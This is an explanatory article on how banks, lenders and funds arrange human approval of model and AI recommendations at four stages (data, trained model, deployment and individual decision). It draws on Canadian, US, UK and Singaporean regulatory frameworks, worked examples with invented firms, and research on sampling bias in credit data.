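# Human sign-off on AI recommendations in lending and investment

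## How a model's recommendation becomes a loan or an investment

Banks, other lenders and investment firms use models to help decide whom to lend to and on what terms, and which shares to buy or sell. The model's output is often a recommendation, a proposed action that a person may accept, change or reject. A sign-off is a recorded approval by a named person or committee with the power to refuse.

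People may also sign off before a model scores its first real customer, by approving the data behind it, the model itself and its release into daily use. Some of these models are simple scorecards that award points for income and payment history. Others are large language models, which generate text and can draft a credit memo (the written case for or against a loan) or investment research.

Two invented firms illustrate the process. The first is a lender that receives 10,000 applications a month, earns £1,000 on each repaid loan and loses £9,000 on each default. The second is a fund that holds £200 million of shares and uses a model to rank its current and potential holdings from most to least attractive.

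### From application form to loan decision

A loan applicant first fills in a form online or in a branch. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens next in German consumer lending, based on a roundtable and 13 interviews with 19 experts from banks, a credit bureau, the financial regulator and debt counselling, among others. The bank gathers its own evidence, such as the applicant's income, spending and account history. It then adds a credit bureau's score, which reflects things like missed payments and existing loans.

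Software combines this evidence into an estimate of creditworthiness. Many lenders express the estimate as a probability of default, the chance that the borrower will fail to repay. A model can learn to estimate this probability from past loans whose outcomes the lender knows. Logistic regression, a long-established method, gives each fact about the applicant a weight, adds up the weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. The banks that Züger and colleagues studied used simpler, fixed rules that management had set, with no machine learning, though front-line staff tended to call the system AI.

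A probability becomes a recommendation once the lender chooses a cut-off. For the invented lender, a loan with default probability *p* has an expected profit of

£1,000 × (1 − *p*) − £9,000 × *p* = £1,000 − £10,000 × *p*

which falls to zero at a default probability of 10%. An applicant at 4% brings in £600 on average, and an applicant at 14% costs the lender £400. Estimates close to 10% could easily sit on the wrong side of the line, so suppose the lender uses three bands. Below 7% the model recommends approval, and above 13% it recommends refusal. Anything in between is a referral: the application leaves the automated path and goes to a case reviewer, the loan officer or risk analyst who decides on it individually.

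German banks display a similar split as a traffic light. Green means front-office staff should generally approve the loan, and red means they should reject it. On yellow, the loan officer contacts a risk analyst, who considers further criteria and can decide largely independently of the system. Staff can also override a recommendation or handle an application manually from the start. One bank adviser described a couple in which the husband had taken a severance payment ten months before his pension began. The payment would comfortably cover the gap, but the rating system treated him as having no income. Part of the problem in such cases is that the form has fixed fields and no space for an explanation.

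The lender then records the decision and sends the applicant either a refusal or an offer stating the amount and interest rate. Where the law requires it, the lender also gives reasons or explains how to contest the outcome.

### From market data to a trade

For share purchases, the fund's model uses many companies' prices, accounts, analysts' profit estimates and sometimes the text of news reports. It forecasts how each share will perform over some period, such as its return over the next three months compared with the market average. Sorting the forecasts produces the ranking.

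Suppose the model forecasts that one company's shares will beat the market by 3 percentage points, ranking it fifth out of 400. The portfolio manager, who is responsible for what the fund holds, weighs that rank against matters the model may not cover, such as a pending takeover bid or the fund's already large holdings in the same industry. The manager may decide to put 2% of the fund, or £4 million, into the company. Once a check confirms that the purchase keeps the fund within its investment limits, a trader or trading program buys the shares, often in small batches to avoid pushing up the price.

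A loan recommendation calls for a yes or no on one applicant, but the investment manager works from a ranking. The fifth-placed share is attractive only in comparison with the 395 below it, so to sign off on buying it, the manager has to trust the forecasts for companies that nobody is proposing to buy.

Language models can also be used earlier in this process, before there is a ranking. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gives the example of an analyst and an AI system developing an investment thesis together. The manager then receives a written argument and has to check its facts as well as its conclusion.

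### Four points where a person can sign

Both paths have the same four places for an approval.

| Sign-off point | Question for the person who signs | What an error can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Are the records accurate, complete and suitable for this use? | Every model that learns from them or uses them |
| Trained model | Does the model predict well enough, and for whom does it fail? | Every application or share it scores |
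| Deployment | Is the model ready for live use, and with what cut-offs and limits? | Every live case, up to 10,000 a month at the lender |
| Individual recommendation | Should this loan or trade go ahead? | One loan or one trade |

The last column shows why the early approvals deserve so much attention. Suppose a lender's old computer system recorded half of all defaults by self-employed borrowers as repaid loans. Their real default rate is 12%, but the model learns a rate of 6% from these records and recommends approval. If 500 such people apply each month and all get loans, the lender expects a profit of £400 on each but loses £200 on average, or £100,000 a month. The losses may take many months to appear because borrowers seldom default straight away.

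A case reviewer at the final stage is unlikely to notice that the historical records were wrong, because nothing in a single application reveals it. Each file shows a 6% risk and a recommendation to approve. By comparison, a reviewer who mistakenly approves one applicant with a 12% risk costs the lender £200 on average.

The fund faces a similar problem. When a company splits each of its shares into two, the share price halves although the company's value has not changed. If the fund's data supplier does not adjust the older prices, the model's input shows a 50% fall. A model that favours shares after a sharp drop will then move every company with an uncorrected split up the ranking, which pushes other shares down.

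Final approval can also spread errors if a reviewer keeps making the same mistake. One adviser told Züger and colleagues about credit staff who rejected businesses in a particular sector because the bank had once had a default there. Such a habit affects every applicant from that sector who reaches those staff, even when the data and the model are sound. The final reviewer is also the only one who can correct some errors, as the severance case shows.

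Regulators' guidance assigns these approvals to different roles, but firms do not always have a clear procedure for them. In October 2026 the FCA published observations on firms' use of AI. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the regulator found that some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, and some had deployed tools before deciding who would govern them.

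Buying a model from a supplier makes the second approval harder. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of British firms used deep technical understanding to oversee AI systems they had built themselves, compared with 24% for systems from outside suppliers. For those systems, most firms relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract.

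### Advising, acting and the rules for approval

A model advises when its output goes to a person who then decides. A system acts when its output takes effect without a fresh human decision, as when software approves a loan and sends out the offer. Mills divides the ground between them into five steps, according to the role left to the human:

- **Operator:** the person uses AI as a tool, for instance to summarise a file.
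- **Collaborator:** the person and the AI system plan and work together.
- **Consultant:** the AI system compares options and recommends, and the person decides.
- **Approver:** the AI system prepares an action, and the person authorises it.
- **Observer:** the AI system acts within agreed limits, and the person monitors the results.

Mills places small-business and specialist lending at the third step, where AI recommends decisions and underwriters (the staff who assess credit risk) guide the unusual cases. A firm should decide how far to move a task down the list partly by how easily it can undo a mistake. A fund can usually sell a share it should not have bought, at some cost, but a lender cannot simply take back a loan once the borrower has spent the money.

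Two other terms are common in law and policy. *Human-in-the-loop* means that a person must approve each output before it takes effect. At the invented lender, that would mean 10,000 human decisions a month. *Human-on-the-loop* means that the system acts while a person watches and can step in. The lender might let software approve every application below 7%, while a manager monitors the daily approval rate and can halt the process. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, recommend human-in-the-loop for medium-risk and high-risk systems and human-on-the-loop for low-risk ones.

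Züger and colleagues apply the term "human-in-the-loop" more broadly, to anyone who significantly affects the quality of decisions at any stage of a system's life. Their definition usefully draws attention to the managers and technical staff who shape every later case. But under this definition, a bank could approve loans automatically and still call its process human-in-the-loop, because people wrote the rules. The narrower sense, in which a person approves each output, is more useful for asking whether anybody looked at a given application. Whether the law counts a decision as automated is a separate question.

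Firms also set rules about who must approve a decision. The "four-eyes" rule requires two people to agree before a decision takes effect. German banks use the phrase for yellow-light cases, in which a risk analyst joins the loan officer. A loan officer who accepts a green light has not met the rule in its strict sense, because the second opinion came from software.

Delegated authority is the largest loan or position that a person may approve alone. If the portfolio manager at the invented fund has an authority of £5 million, she can approve the £4 million purchase herself, but a £6 million purchase would go to someone more senior or to a committee. In German consumer lending, banks similarly involve more people in assessing loans above about €1 million.

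### How common AI advice and full automation are

The most recent British evidence is the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. The figure was 75% in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), but the mix of firms and the scope of the questions changed between the two surveys. The results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes.

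The 2026 survey also asked about AI agents, systems that can carry out steps towards a goal as well as produce an answer. The 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire could report more than one kind. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support for human decisions | 80% |
| Actions within predefined rules | 46% |
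| Some autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Broad autonomy with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, for any of the most sensitive tasks, such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. Agents in these firms therefore normally give advice.

These figures do not measure how many loans are approved without a person. Mills distinguishes automation from autonomy, noting that many lenders already assessed applications automatically and that adding AI to such a process does not change the human role. A rule-based system that approves every green-light application may involve no AI agent. The 2024 survey covered individual uses of AI, and Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that 55% of them involved some automated decision-making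 and only 2% were fully autonomous. The 2026 figure for full autonomy is also 2%, but it is a share of firms, so comparing the two cannot show whether full autonomy has become more common.

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, drew on 628 organisations, including 352 financial firms. Of the financial firms, 81% were adopting AI at some level, and 54% were at least piloting it for credit risk and underwriting. Investment uses were more common in advanced economies, where 69% of firms were at least piloting AI for investment research and 48% for trading and portfolio analysis, compared with 53% and 35% in emerging and developing economies. Most of this activity was still at the pilot or development stage.

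The Centre's survey of AI vendors suggests more automation than the British figures do. It asked vendors for the most autonomous option their products allow. For 21% of vendors, this was a system that recommends while a person decides; for 29%, one that acts with human approval; for 26%, one that acts while a person can intervene; and for 24%, full autonomy. These figures describe what the products can do, and a bank that buys a fully autonomous product may still require a person to sign off on every loan. The Centre also warns, in a passage quoted in Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, that errors become harder to detect as decisions become more automated.

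## Who signs at each stage

In *Guideline E-23* (2025), Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), sets out who should do what when a bank or insurer relies on a model. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027 and applies to every federally regulated financial institution. It covers simple statistical models as well as machine learning, so the same rules apply to a scorecard and to a language model that drafts credit memos.

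### The roles in Canada's guideline

The model owner coordinates the model's development, release, monitoring and upkeep. The developer designs and builds it and documents the method. The model reviewer, whom many firms call a validator, examines its logic, data, assumptions and performance. The model approver, who may be one person or a committee, has the authority to approve it for use. The user relies on its output to make business decisions. At the invented lender, the users are loan officers and risk analysts, and at the fund, the user is the portfolio manager.

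OSFI lets the owner also be the developer or a user, which suits a small lender where the head of credit commissions the scorecard and uses it every day. But the review must be independent of development. A lender with only two modellers could have one build the scorecard and the other test it, or hire an outside firm to test it, which OSFI also accepts.

The validator reports findings to the approver and recommends whether to approve the model. The approver then decides whether the model suits its intended use. A model with known weaknesses can still pass if the firm compensates for them, or if the people involved can justify using it anyway. Suppose the lender's validator finds that the model predicts poorly for people who became self-employed within the past year. The approver might approve the model on condition that all such applicants go to a case reviewer. The approver's job is therefore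 partly to decide which known flaws the firm will accept, which requires more seniority than finding them.

OSFI expects firms to keep an inventory that records each model's reviewer, approver, approved uses, limitations and next review date. If newly self-employed borrowers start to default two years later, the lender can look up who knew about the weakness and what conditions they set.

The Canadian roles fit the sign-offs on the trained model and its deployment better than the other two, on the data and on each recommendation. OSFI sets standards for data and expects the validator to look at data quality, but its list of roles has no data approver. The list also doesn't make the user responsible for formally approving each recommendation. A firm that wants either of these sign-offs has to design it.

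### How a risk rating sets the level of approval

OSFI also expects every model to have a risk rating, or risk tier. The rating combines measurable factors, such as the size and growth of the loan portfolio the model covers, with matters of judgement, such as the model's complexity, its autonomy, the reliability of its data and its effect on customers. A higher rating means more testing, deeper and more frequent review, fuller documentation, closer monitoring and approval at a more senior level.

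OSFI lets each firm decide how many ratings to use and which job titles approve models at each one. The invented lender might have three ratings. A model that predicts how many customers will phone the call centre next week gets a low rating, and the head of validation can approve it. A model that suggests credit limits for existing customers gets a medium rating and goes to the chief risk officer for approval. The main scorecard, which affects all 10,000 applications a month, gets a high rating, and the chief risk officer signs for it only after a model risk committee has debated it.

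The rating depends on inherent risk, the risk before the firm adds any controls. OSFI does not want residual risk, the part that remains after controls, to drive the main decisions about oversight. If controls could lower the rating, a development team could promise careful monitoring and send its model to a more junior approver before anyone knew whether the monitoring worked.

Teams can also avoid senior approval by starting small. A scorecard that handles 200 applications a month in a pilot might fairly get a medium rating. If the lender then extends it to 5,000 a month, the original approver no longer has enough authority, even though the code hasn't changed. OSFI expects firms to revisit the rating when a model's use changes materially, the validator to confirm or challenge it, and the approver to affirm it. The lender could also write a ceiling into the first approval, such as 500 applications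 a month, and require a new decision to exceed it.

### A sign-off table for the two firms

The table below extends the Canadian roles to all four stages. It is a proposal for the two invented firms, and no regulator requires this exact arrangement. In the table, "challenges" means effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force a change.

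| Stage | Prepares | Challenges | Signs | Can stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data team and developers | Validator, working from original records | Manager of the unit that produces or buys the records | That manager or the validator |
| Trained model | Developer | Validator | Model approver in the risk function, at the level the risk tier requires | Model approver or chief risk officer |
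| Deployment | Model owner and technology staff | Risk, compliance and the staff who will use the model | Head of lending, or the fund's chief investment officer | Model owner, the person who signed, or chief risk officer |
| Individual recommendation | The model, plus staff who gather documents | A second reviewer for large or unusual cases | Case reviewer, within delegated authority | Case reviewer for that case; a duty manager for a run of bad cases |

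For data, the main alternative signatory is a central data office, which knows the computer systems and can apply one standard across the firm but may not know what the entries mean. In the earlier example, an old system recorded defaults as repaid loans. The staff who chased those borrowers for payment would know that they had defaulted, so their manager is the better signatory. This manager also has a reason to defend the department's record-keeping, so the validator should draw a sample and compare it with the original loan files.

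Either the business line or the risk function could sign off on the trained model. The head of lending is a reasonable choice because that person knows the customers and has to meet a profit target, but a target for new loans also makes an optimistic model attractive. The risk function has the opposite bias, because the profit lost when it turns down a sound model appears in somebody else's accounts.

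Having different parties give the two middle approvals deals with both biases. The risk function signs the trained model if its predictions are good enough. The business line then signs the deployment if it wants to lend on those predictions, at these cut-offs, with the staff it has. Either can refuse. If a small firm uses one approver for both steps to save time, that person may find it awkward to refuse deployment after publicly backing the model.

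At the last stage, a loan officer knows the applicant better than a risk analyst does but may be under pressure to lend. The German practice of involving analysts only in yellow-light cases seems sensible because analysts are scarce. At the fund, the portfolio manager signs for purchases within her £5 million authority. If every trade went to a committee, prices could change before it met, so a committee makes sense only for the larger positions.

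Firms also have to choose whether a committee or a named individual signs, particularly for the trained model. OSFI allows both and notes that the approver often belongs to a higher body such as a model risk committee. A committee brings together knowledge of statistics, law and lending, and an executive will find it harder to pressure several people than one. But each member can assume that someone else has read the details. As a compromise, the lender has the committee debate its main scorecard and the chief risk officer sign it, and the minutes record who disagreed and why.

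More people should be able to stop a model than to start one, because waiting for the approver to return from holiday could allow hundreds of bad decisions. But a complete halt costs a lender income from sound loans, and staff may hesitate to order one, so it helps to have a partial stop available. If the validator suspects the records for self-employed borrowers, she could send those 500 applications a month to case reviewers and leave the rest of the system running. Restarting should need the same signature as the original release. Otherwise a manager under pressure could reverse the stop the next morning.

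### Risk tiers in the US examiner framework

Canada's rating applies to a model. US examiners now have a scheme for looking more closely at what a particular use allows the system to do. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks, announced it on 4 November 2026 in a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the term "super intelligence" follows a recent executive order and covers the same technologies as "artificial intelligence". It does not mean systems that exceed human ability.

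The OCC groups 16 topics for examiners under six pillars. Purpose covers what the system may do, and risk covers the consequences if its output or action is wrong. Control covers the safeguards against improper actions, and oversight covers who monitors the system and who is accountable for it. Resilience is the bank's ability to contain a failure and keep working, and assurance is the evidence that the controls still function. Sign-off falls mainly under oversight, where the OCC suggests that banks may name accountable executives and an owner for each use, and require approval at meaningful points in a system's life.

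The framework also has four illustrative tiers. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the seven factors they are based on: the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the impact on customers or finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and provenance (where the system came from). Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) sets out the tiers with the OCC's examples, which the table below shortens.

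| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly, partly or fully on its own; hard to reverse; high impact | Real-time credit decisions, autonomous payments, market access |
| 2: High | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision; a person monitors | AI-assisted underwriting, messages to customers that an agent initiates |
| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision; a person must approve; reversible | Document summaries for credit memos, agent-assisted research |
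| 4: Low | No customer or financial data; no direct action; full human control | Internal productivity tools, general staff questions |

The same language model could fall into three of these tiers at the invented lender. If it only summarises bank statements for a credit memo, it resembles the Tier 3 example. If it also recommends approval or refusal, it looks more like AI-assisted underwriting, in Tier 2. If the lender lets it approve applicants and send offers by itself, it belongs in Tier 1. At the fund, a research assistant would start in Tier 3 and move to Tier 1 once it was allowed to place orders. The person who signs therefore needs to know the system's permissions, and a change to those permissions should trigger a new approval even if the model stays the same.

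The OCC's framework is a less natural fit for the lender's ordinary scorecard. The OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). Separate US guidance on model risk, which the banking agencies revised in April 2026 as SR 26-2, still governs non-generative models. The framework's tiers also have no scoring formula or fixed set of controls, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). A bank that wanted each tier to have its own level of approver would have to set those levels itself, much as OSFI expects Canadian firms to do with their ratings.

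The American tiers have a weakness that OSFI's reliance on inherent risk helps to avoid. Tier 3 requires a person to approve the output, while Tier 2 covers systems that a person only monitors. Adding a human reviewer can therefore move a use into a lower tier, where examiners may give it less attention. If the reviewer approves everything without reading it, the bank gets the lower tier without the protection that justified it. Crowell & Moring's lawyers therefore advise banks to be ready to back up any human oversight their risk assessments rely on, for example with records of approvals and interventions.

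### What a human reviewer needs

The OCC warns against human roles that amount to "a nominal click". According to National Law Review's account of the framework, a reviewer must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate, reject, change or halt what the system does.

These four conditions can fail separately. A new loan officer may have every document and plenty of time but not know that a seasonal business needs a different test of affordability. An experienced analyst may see only the model's one-page summary, while the bank statements are in another system. A loan officer who is formally allowed to reject a recommendation still lacks authority if she must write a long justification to reject it but can accept it with one keystroke.

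Capacity is the easiest to calculate. Suppose 2,000 of the lender's monthly applications fall in the referral band and go to two case reviewers, each with 140 working hours a month for the job. The time per application is

280 hours × 60 ÷ 2,000 = 8.4 minutes

Eight minutes might be enough to check a payslip against a form, but not to phone the applicant and learn about a severance payment. Greenberg Traurig likewise reports the OCC's concern that high-volume approvals may undermine oversight. The head of lending should see this calculation when signing off on the deployment, because they can hire a third reviewer or narrow the referral band and the case reviewers cannot.

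### The framework's legal weight and its critics

The OCC framework does not bind banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the agency wrote it as a resource for examiners and does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Departing from the framework does not by itself justify a "matter requiring attention", the formal notice by which examiners tell a bank to fix something. Crowell & Moring explains that, under standards that took effect on 2 November, such a notice requires an actual breach of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for material financial risk.

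Banks will probably still read the framework closely, because an examiner who consults it is likely to ask who approved a system and what that person saw. The law on credit decisions also applies whether or not a bank uses AI.

Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for tougher financial oversight, argued on 23 November that the framework leaves borrowers unprotected. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) summarises the case. The group says the OCC does not address the risk that a model will refuse creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. Its Phillip Basil added that the OCC omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

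The first criticism is partly right. The OCC treats explainability as a factor in tiering. According to Legal 500, this includes whether the bank can trace an output to a reason good enough for an adverse action notice, the explanation that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. But a poor explainability score only pushes a use towards a higher tier and does not stop the bank from using a model whose refusals nobody can explain. The framework also provides neither of the protections that Better Markets had called for a week earlier, which were a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and independent audits of lending models.

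Basil's complaints also have some support in law firms' published summaries. Morrison Foerster reports that examiners should not treat AI as a separate risk category and that banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk. Under oversight, though, it reports that the board and senior management may establish one. The two statements are consistent if the second is read as an option. The OCC suggests that boards and senior managers *may* assign roles and receive reports, which is weaker than saying the board is responsible for the result. This gives a bank little reason to choose more senior approvers.

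### Singapore's named people and two deadlines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, places more emphasis on the firm's leadership. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that MAS issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies. The guidelines would cover the invented fund if it were a financial institution in Singapore, but the OCC would have no reason to examine it.

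The board and senior management must oversee AI effectively, with clear accountabilities, and this includes setting the firm's policies and its appetite for AI risk. They do not need a special AI committee if an existing one can do the work, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. The lender's model risk committee could therefore oversee the credit-memo writer as well as the scorecard. A second committee might weaken oversight if each assumed that the other had examined the data.

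MAS also expects firms to keep an inventory of AI uses. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* says the entries should include approved uses, training data and the people accountable. This settles part of the argument between committees and individuals, because a firm that lets a committee decide still has to record who is accountable. MAS considers a basic policy sufficient for uses such as proofreading emails, but credit decisions call for stricter scrutiny and stronger controls.

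Firms have until 7 October 2027 to meet the first part of the guidelines, which covers governance, the inventory and the ability to assess risks. They have another year to meet the second part, which covers testing, monitoring, human control and skilled staff. The Business Times gives that deadline as 7 October 2028, and The Straits Times gives it as 8 October. The order is practical because a firm cannot control systems it has not listed. But the inventory could name a person as accountable for a lending model up to a year before the firm must have all the controls in place.

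MAS also holds firms accountable for AI they buy from suppliers. If a firm cannot bring a supplier's service within its risk appetite, it should consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. The accountable person can do this only if the contract allows it. The OCC also encourages banks to consider whether they have sufficient rights to restrict or terminate a supplier's system, National Law Review reports. Firms should check these rights before anyone signs off on the deployment.

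### When four approvals amount to one

Four signatures look safer than one, but how much safer depends on whether the signers can miss the same things. Suppose each of the four approvals catches 70% of flaws and misses 30%. If the approvals are statistically independent, so that one person's failure to notice a flaw does not make the next person's failure any more likely, the share of flaws that gets past all four is

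0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.3⁴ = 0.0081

or about 0.8%. Out of 1,000 flaws, eight reach a customer or the fund.

Now suppose all four people rely on the same validation report, so each of them catches only the flaws it describes. Each person still catches 70% of flaws, but 30% now get past all four, or 300 out of 1,000. This is the worst case, because the share that gets past all four can't exceed the share that any one of them misses.

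Most firms will be somewhere in between, and a little dependence does a lot of damage. If the four rely wholly on the shared report for one flaw in ten and work independently on the other nine, the share that passes is

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 0.81% = 3.7%

which is more than four times the figure for full independence. At one flaw in two, it is about 15%.

In Canada, OSFI's approver typically decides after considering the validator's findings, so the approver will usually miss any flaw that the validator missed. That is acceptable if the firm relies on the approver to judge known weaknesses, but it is a mistake to count the approval as a second search for unknown ones.

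Some signers cannot see a given flaw at all. For example, the case reviewer, who gives the fourth approval, cannot see that the lender recorded defaults wrongly. Even with three independent approvals before that, 2.7% of such flaws would pass. If the deployment approver does not look at historical records either, 9% would pass.

Extra approvals can also make people less careful. Someone who knows that three colleagues will check the same model may spend an hour on it where a sole approver would spend a day. If each of four people therefore catches only 40% of flaws, 13% get past all four (0.6⁴), even if their errors are fully independent. Two people who each catch 70%, also independently, would let through 9% (0.3²). These catch rates are assumptions, but the comparison is a reason for firms to ask what a new signature adds before requiring it.

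Signers who look for different things can do better than independent signers, because one can be strong where another is weak, and fewer flaws then pass than the multiplication predicts. A firm can encourage this by giving each signer evidence that the others did not use. At the lender, the manager who signs the data could trace 50 loans back to their original files. The validator could rerun the tests from raw records instead of checking the developer's charts. The head of lending could look at a month of recommendations that the model made on live applications while staff decided without it. The case reviewer could open the bank statements before reading the model's summary. A language model that helps write the developer's report should not also be the validator's main tool for checking it, since it might miss the same error twice.

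## Approving the data

The person who signs off on the data decides which past cases a model may learn from and which facts about those cases it may use. At the invented lender, that person is the manager whose unit produced the records. OSFI sets five standards for data, and the person signing off can ask for evidence that the data meets each one.

| OSFI's standard | Meaning | What the lender's signatory could ask to see |
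|---|---|---|
| Accurate and fit for use | No material errors; the firm understands and manages any bias | Counts of missing, extreme and contradictory entries |
| Relevant and representative | The data reflect the people the model will score | A comparison of past borrowers with this year's applicants |
| Compliant | The data meet the law and the firm's own rules on ethics and privacy | The legal basis for using each field |
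| Traceable | The firm has documented where the data came from and what happened to them | The source of each field and every later change to it |
| Timely | The firm updates the data often enough | The dates of the oldest and newest loans |

OSFI does not say how many errors are material or how old the data can be. The signatory has to set those limits, preferably before the developers deliver the data and start asking for a quick answer.

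### The outcome and the past cases

A lending model learns from past loans, each labeled with how it turned out. The lender might define default as falling 90 days behind within a year of borrowing. Under that definition, someone who stops paying in month 14 counts as a good borrower. A three-year definition would count that person as a defaulter, but the newest usable loans would then be three years old.

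Loans that are too recent distort the default rate. Suppose the lender has 6,000 older loans, of which 300 defaulted, a rate of 5%. If a developer adds 1,500 loans made last month, none can yet be 90 days late, and the rate drops to 4%. The lender should leave out every loan less than a year old, including any that have already defaulted, because keeping only the early defaults would make the rate too high.

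Sometimes a developer has no repayment records and uses a substitute label. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses bank account ownership, recorded in African survey data, as a stand-in for whether a digital lender would consider a person at all. The study warns against applying its fairness measurements to default. A rural person may lack an account because of how banks supply services in rural areas, a factor with no equivalent in default prediction. OSFI accepts such proxy data if the firm controls their quality and documents their origin and use.

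The signatory should also look at defaults within each group of applicants. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the non-profit developed with a group of banks, recommends comparing default rates by segment and over time. If only 150 of the 6,000 loans went to newly self-employed people and five of those loans defaulted, the model couldn't learn much about the group from so few defaults, and one more would raise the group's default rate from 3.3% to 4%.

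### The applicants nobody lent to

A lender knows how its borrowers behaved but not what the people it refused would have done. Suppose it approved 6,000 of 10,000 past applicants, and 300 of them defaulted. If 20% of the 4,000 it refused would also have defaulted, that adds 800, and the true rate is

(300 + 800) ÷ 10,000 = 11%

while the training data show 5%. At the invented lender, an average loan earns £500 at a 5% default rate and loses £100 at 11%.

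This gap does not always spoil a model. If the lender based refusals only on facts that are still in the data, and some similar people got loans, logistic regression can still learn the right risk for each type of applicant. The model goes wrong when loan officers acted on something they didn't record, such as an evasive answer on the phone. Approved applicants are then safer than refused applicants who look the same on file.

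The model also has to extrapolate when nobody similar ever got a loan. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) examines 1.8 million applications made in 2014 to LendingClub, a US online lender. The lowest credit score among funded loans was 662, and 66% of the declined applications, more than a million, fell below it. The funded loans give no direct evidence about those applicants.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data that few researchers get. Monedo, a company making small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused. Of the loans approved at random, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of those approved in the usual way.

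### Reject inference and its limits

Reject inference methods estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. The crudest method labels them all as defaults. Another scores them with a model trained on approved loans and labels those above a chosen risk level as defaults.

In *parcelling*, an analyst sorts refused applicants into score bands and assumes a default rate for each. If approved borrowers in one band default at 8%, the analyst might assume that refused applicants in that band default one and a half times as often, at 12%, and label 60 out of 500 as defaults. *Reweighting* makes some approved borrowers count for more. If the lender approved one in five applicants of a certain type, each approved borrower of that type counts as five.

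All of these methods rest on assumptions that lenders cannot confirm from the approved loans. When Kozodoi and colleagues tried nine methods on the Monedo data, only four ranked above ignoring the refused applicants, and labelling them all as defaults came last. The researchers' own method, which labels only those refused applicants who are neither very like nor very unlike the approved ones, came first. Across approval rates from 20% to 40%, it cut the share of bad loans among approvals from 23.9% to 22.1%, a useful but small reduction. *Reject Inference* (2025), a research abstract from Edinburgh, reports that researchers still disagree about whether the gains are moderate or pure chance.

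Bücker gives a reason to doubt that a lender can fix the problem with its own records. To correct for loan officers' unrecorded reasons, statisticians look for a field that predicts repayment but did not affect approval. If approved and refused applicants with otherwise similar files differ on that field, the difference must come from how likely they were to repay. But a good scorecard already uses every field that predicts repayment, so any field informative enough for the correction has also affected approval.

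Bücker tested this on 9,780 applications to a German bank. An earlier study that Bücker co-wrote had relied on how many months applicants had lived at their current address, which had almost no connection with repayment. As a result, the estimate of how strongly the bank favoured good risks was nearly useless, since their odds of approval could have been anywhere from 1.6 to 630,000 times those of bad risks.

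The more reliable remedy is to lend to a few of the people the model would refuse. If the invented lender approved 200 of its refused applicants at random, it would expect about 40 defaults and could estimate the group's default rate to within about 5.5 percentage points. At an average loss of £1,000 a loan, the experiment would cost £200,000, and some borrowers would end up with debts they couldn't pay. Sampling only people just below the cut-off would be cheaper, but the lender would learn nothing about those far below it.

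Waiting for more data does not solve the problem. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2025), in *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction*, simulated a bank that regularly retrained its model on the customers it had approved. Precision and recall, two common performance measures, improved over time, while overall accuracy fell slightly. The bank learned about every bad loan it made but never found out which rejected applicants would have repaid, so the model seemed to improve as its bias grew.

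Lenders that keep refused applications also need to record them the same way as approved ones. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which uses LendingClub's 2012 files, points out that the file of refused applications gives the amount each person requested, while the credit department may already have reduced the amount shown for an issued loan. A developer who merged the two columns would mix requests with lending decisions. A traceable record of each field should expose this kind of error.

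### Fields that stand in for race or sex

Deleting the columns for race and sex does not remove the information if other fields, called proxies, carry it. In a segregated city, postcode correlates strongly with race, and a long career break may correlate with sex. A machine-learning model can also combine several weak proxies into a strong one.

One check is to try to predict race or sex from the remaining fields. Lenders often don't have applicants' race or sex on file, but they can estimate them. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) audited an online lender using a sample of 125,345 applicants. It estimated race with BISG, a standard method that infers the probability of each race from surname and address.

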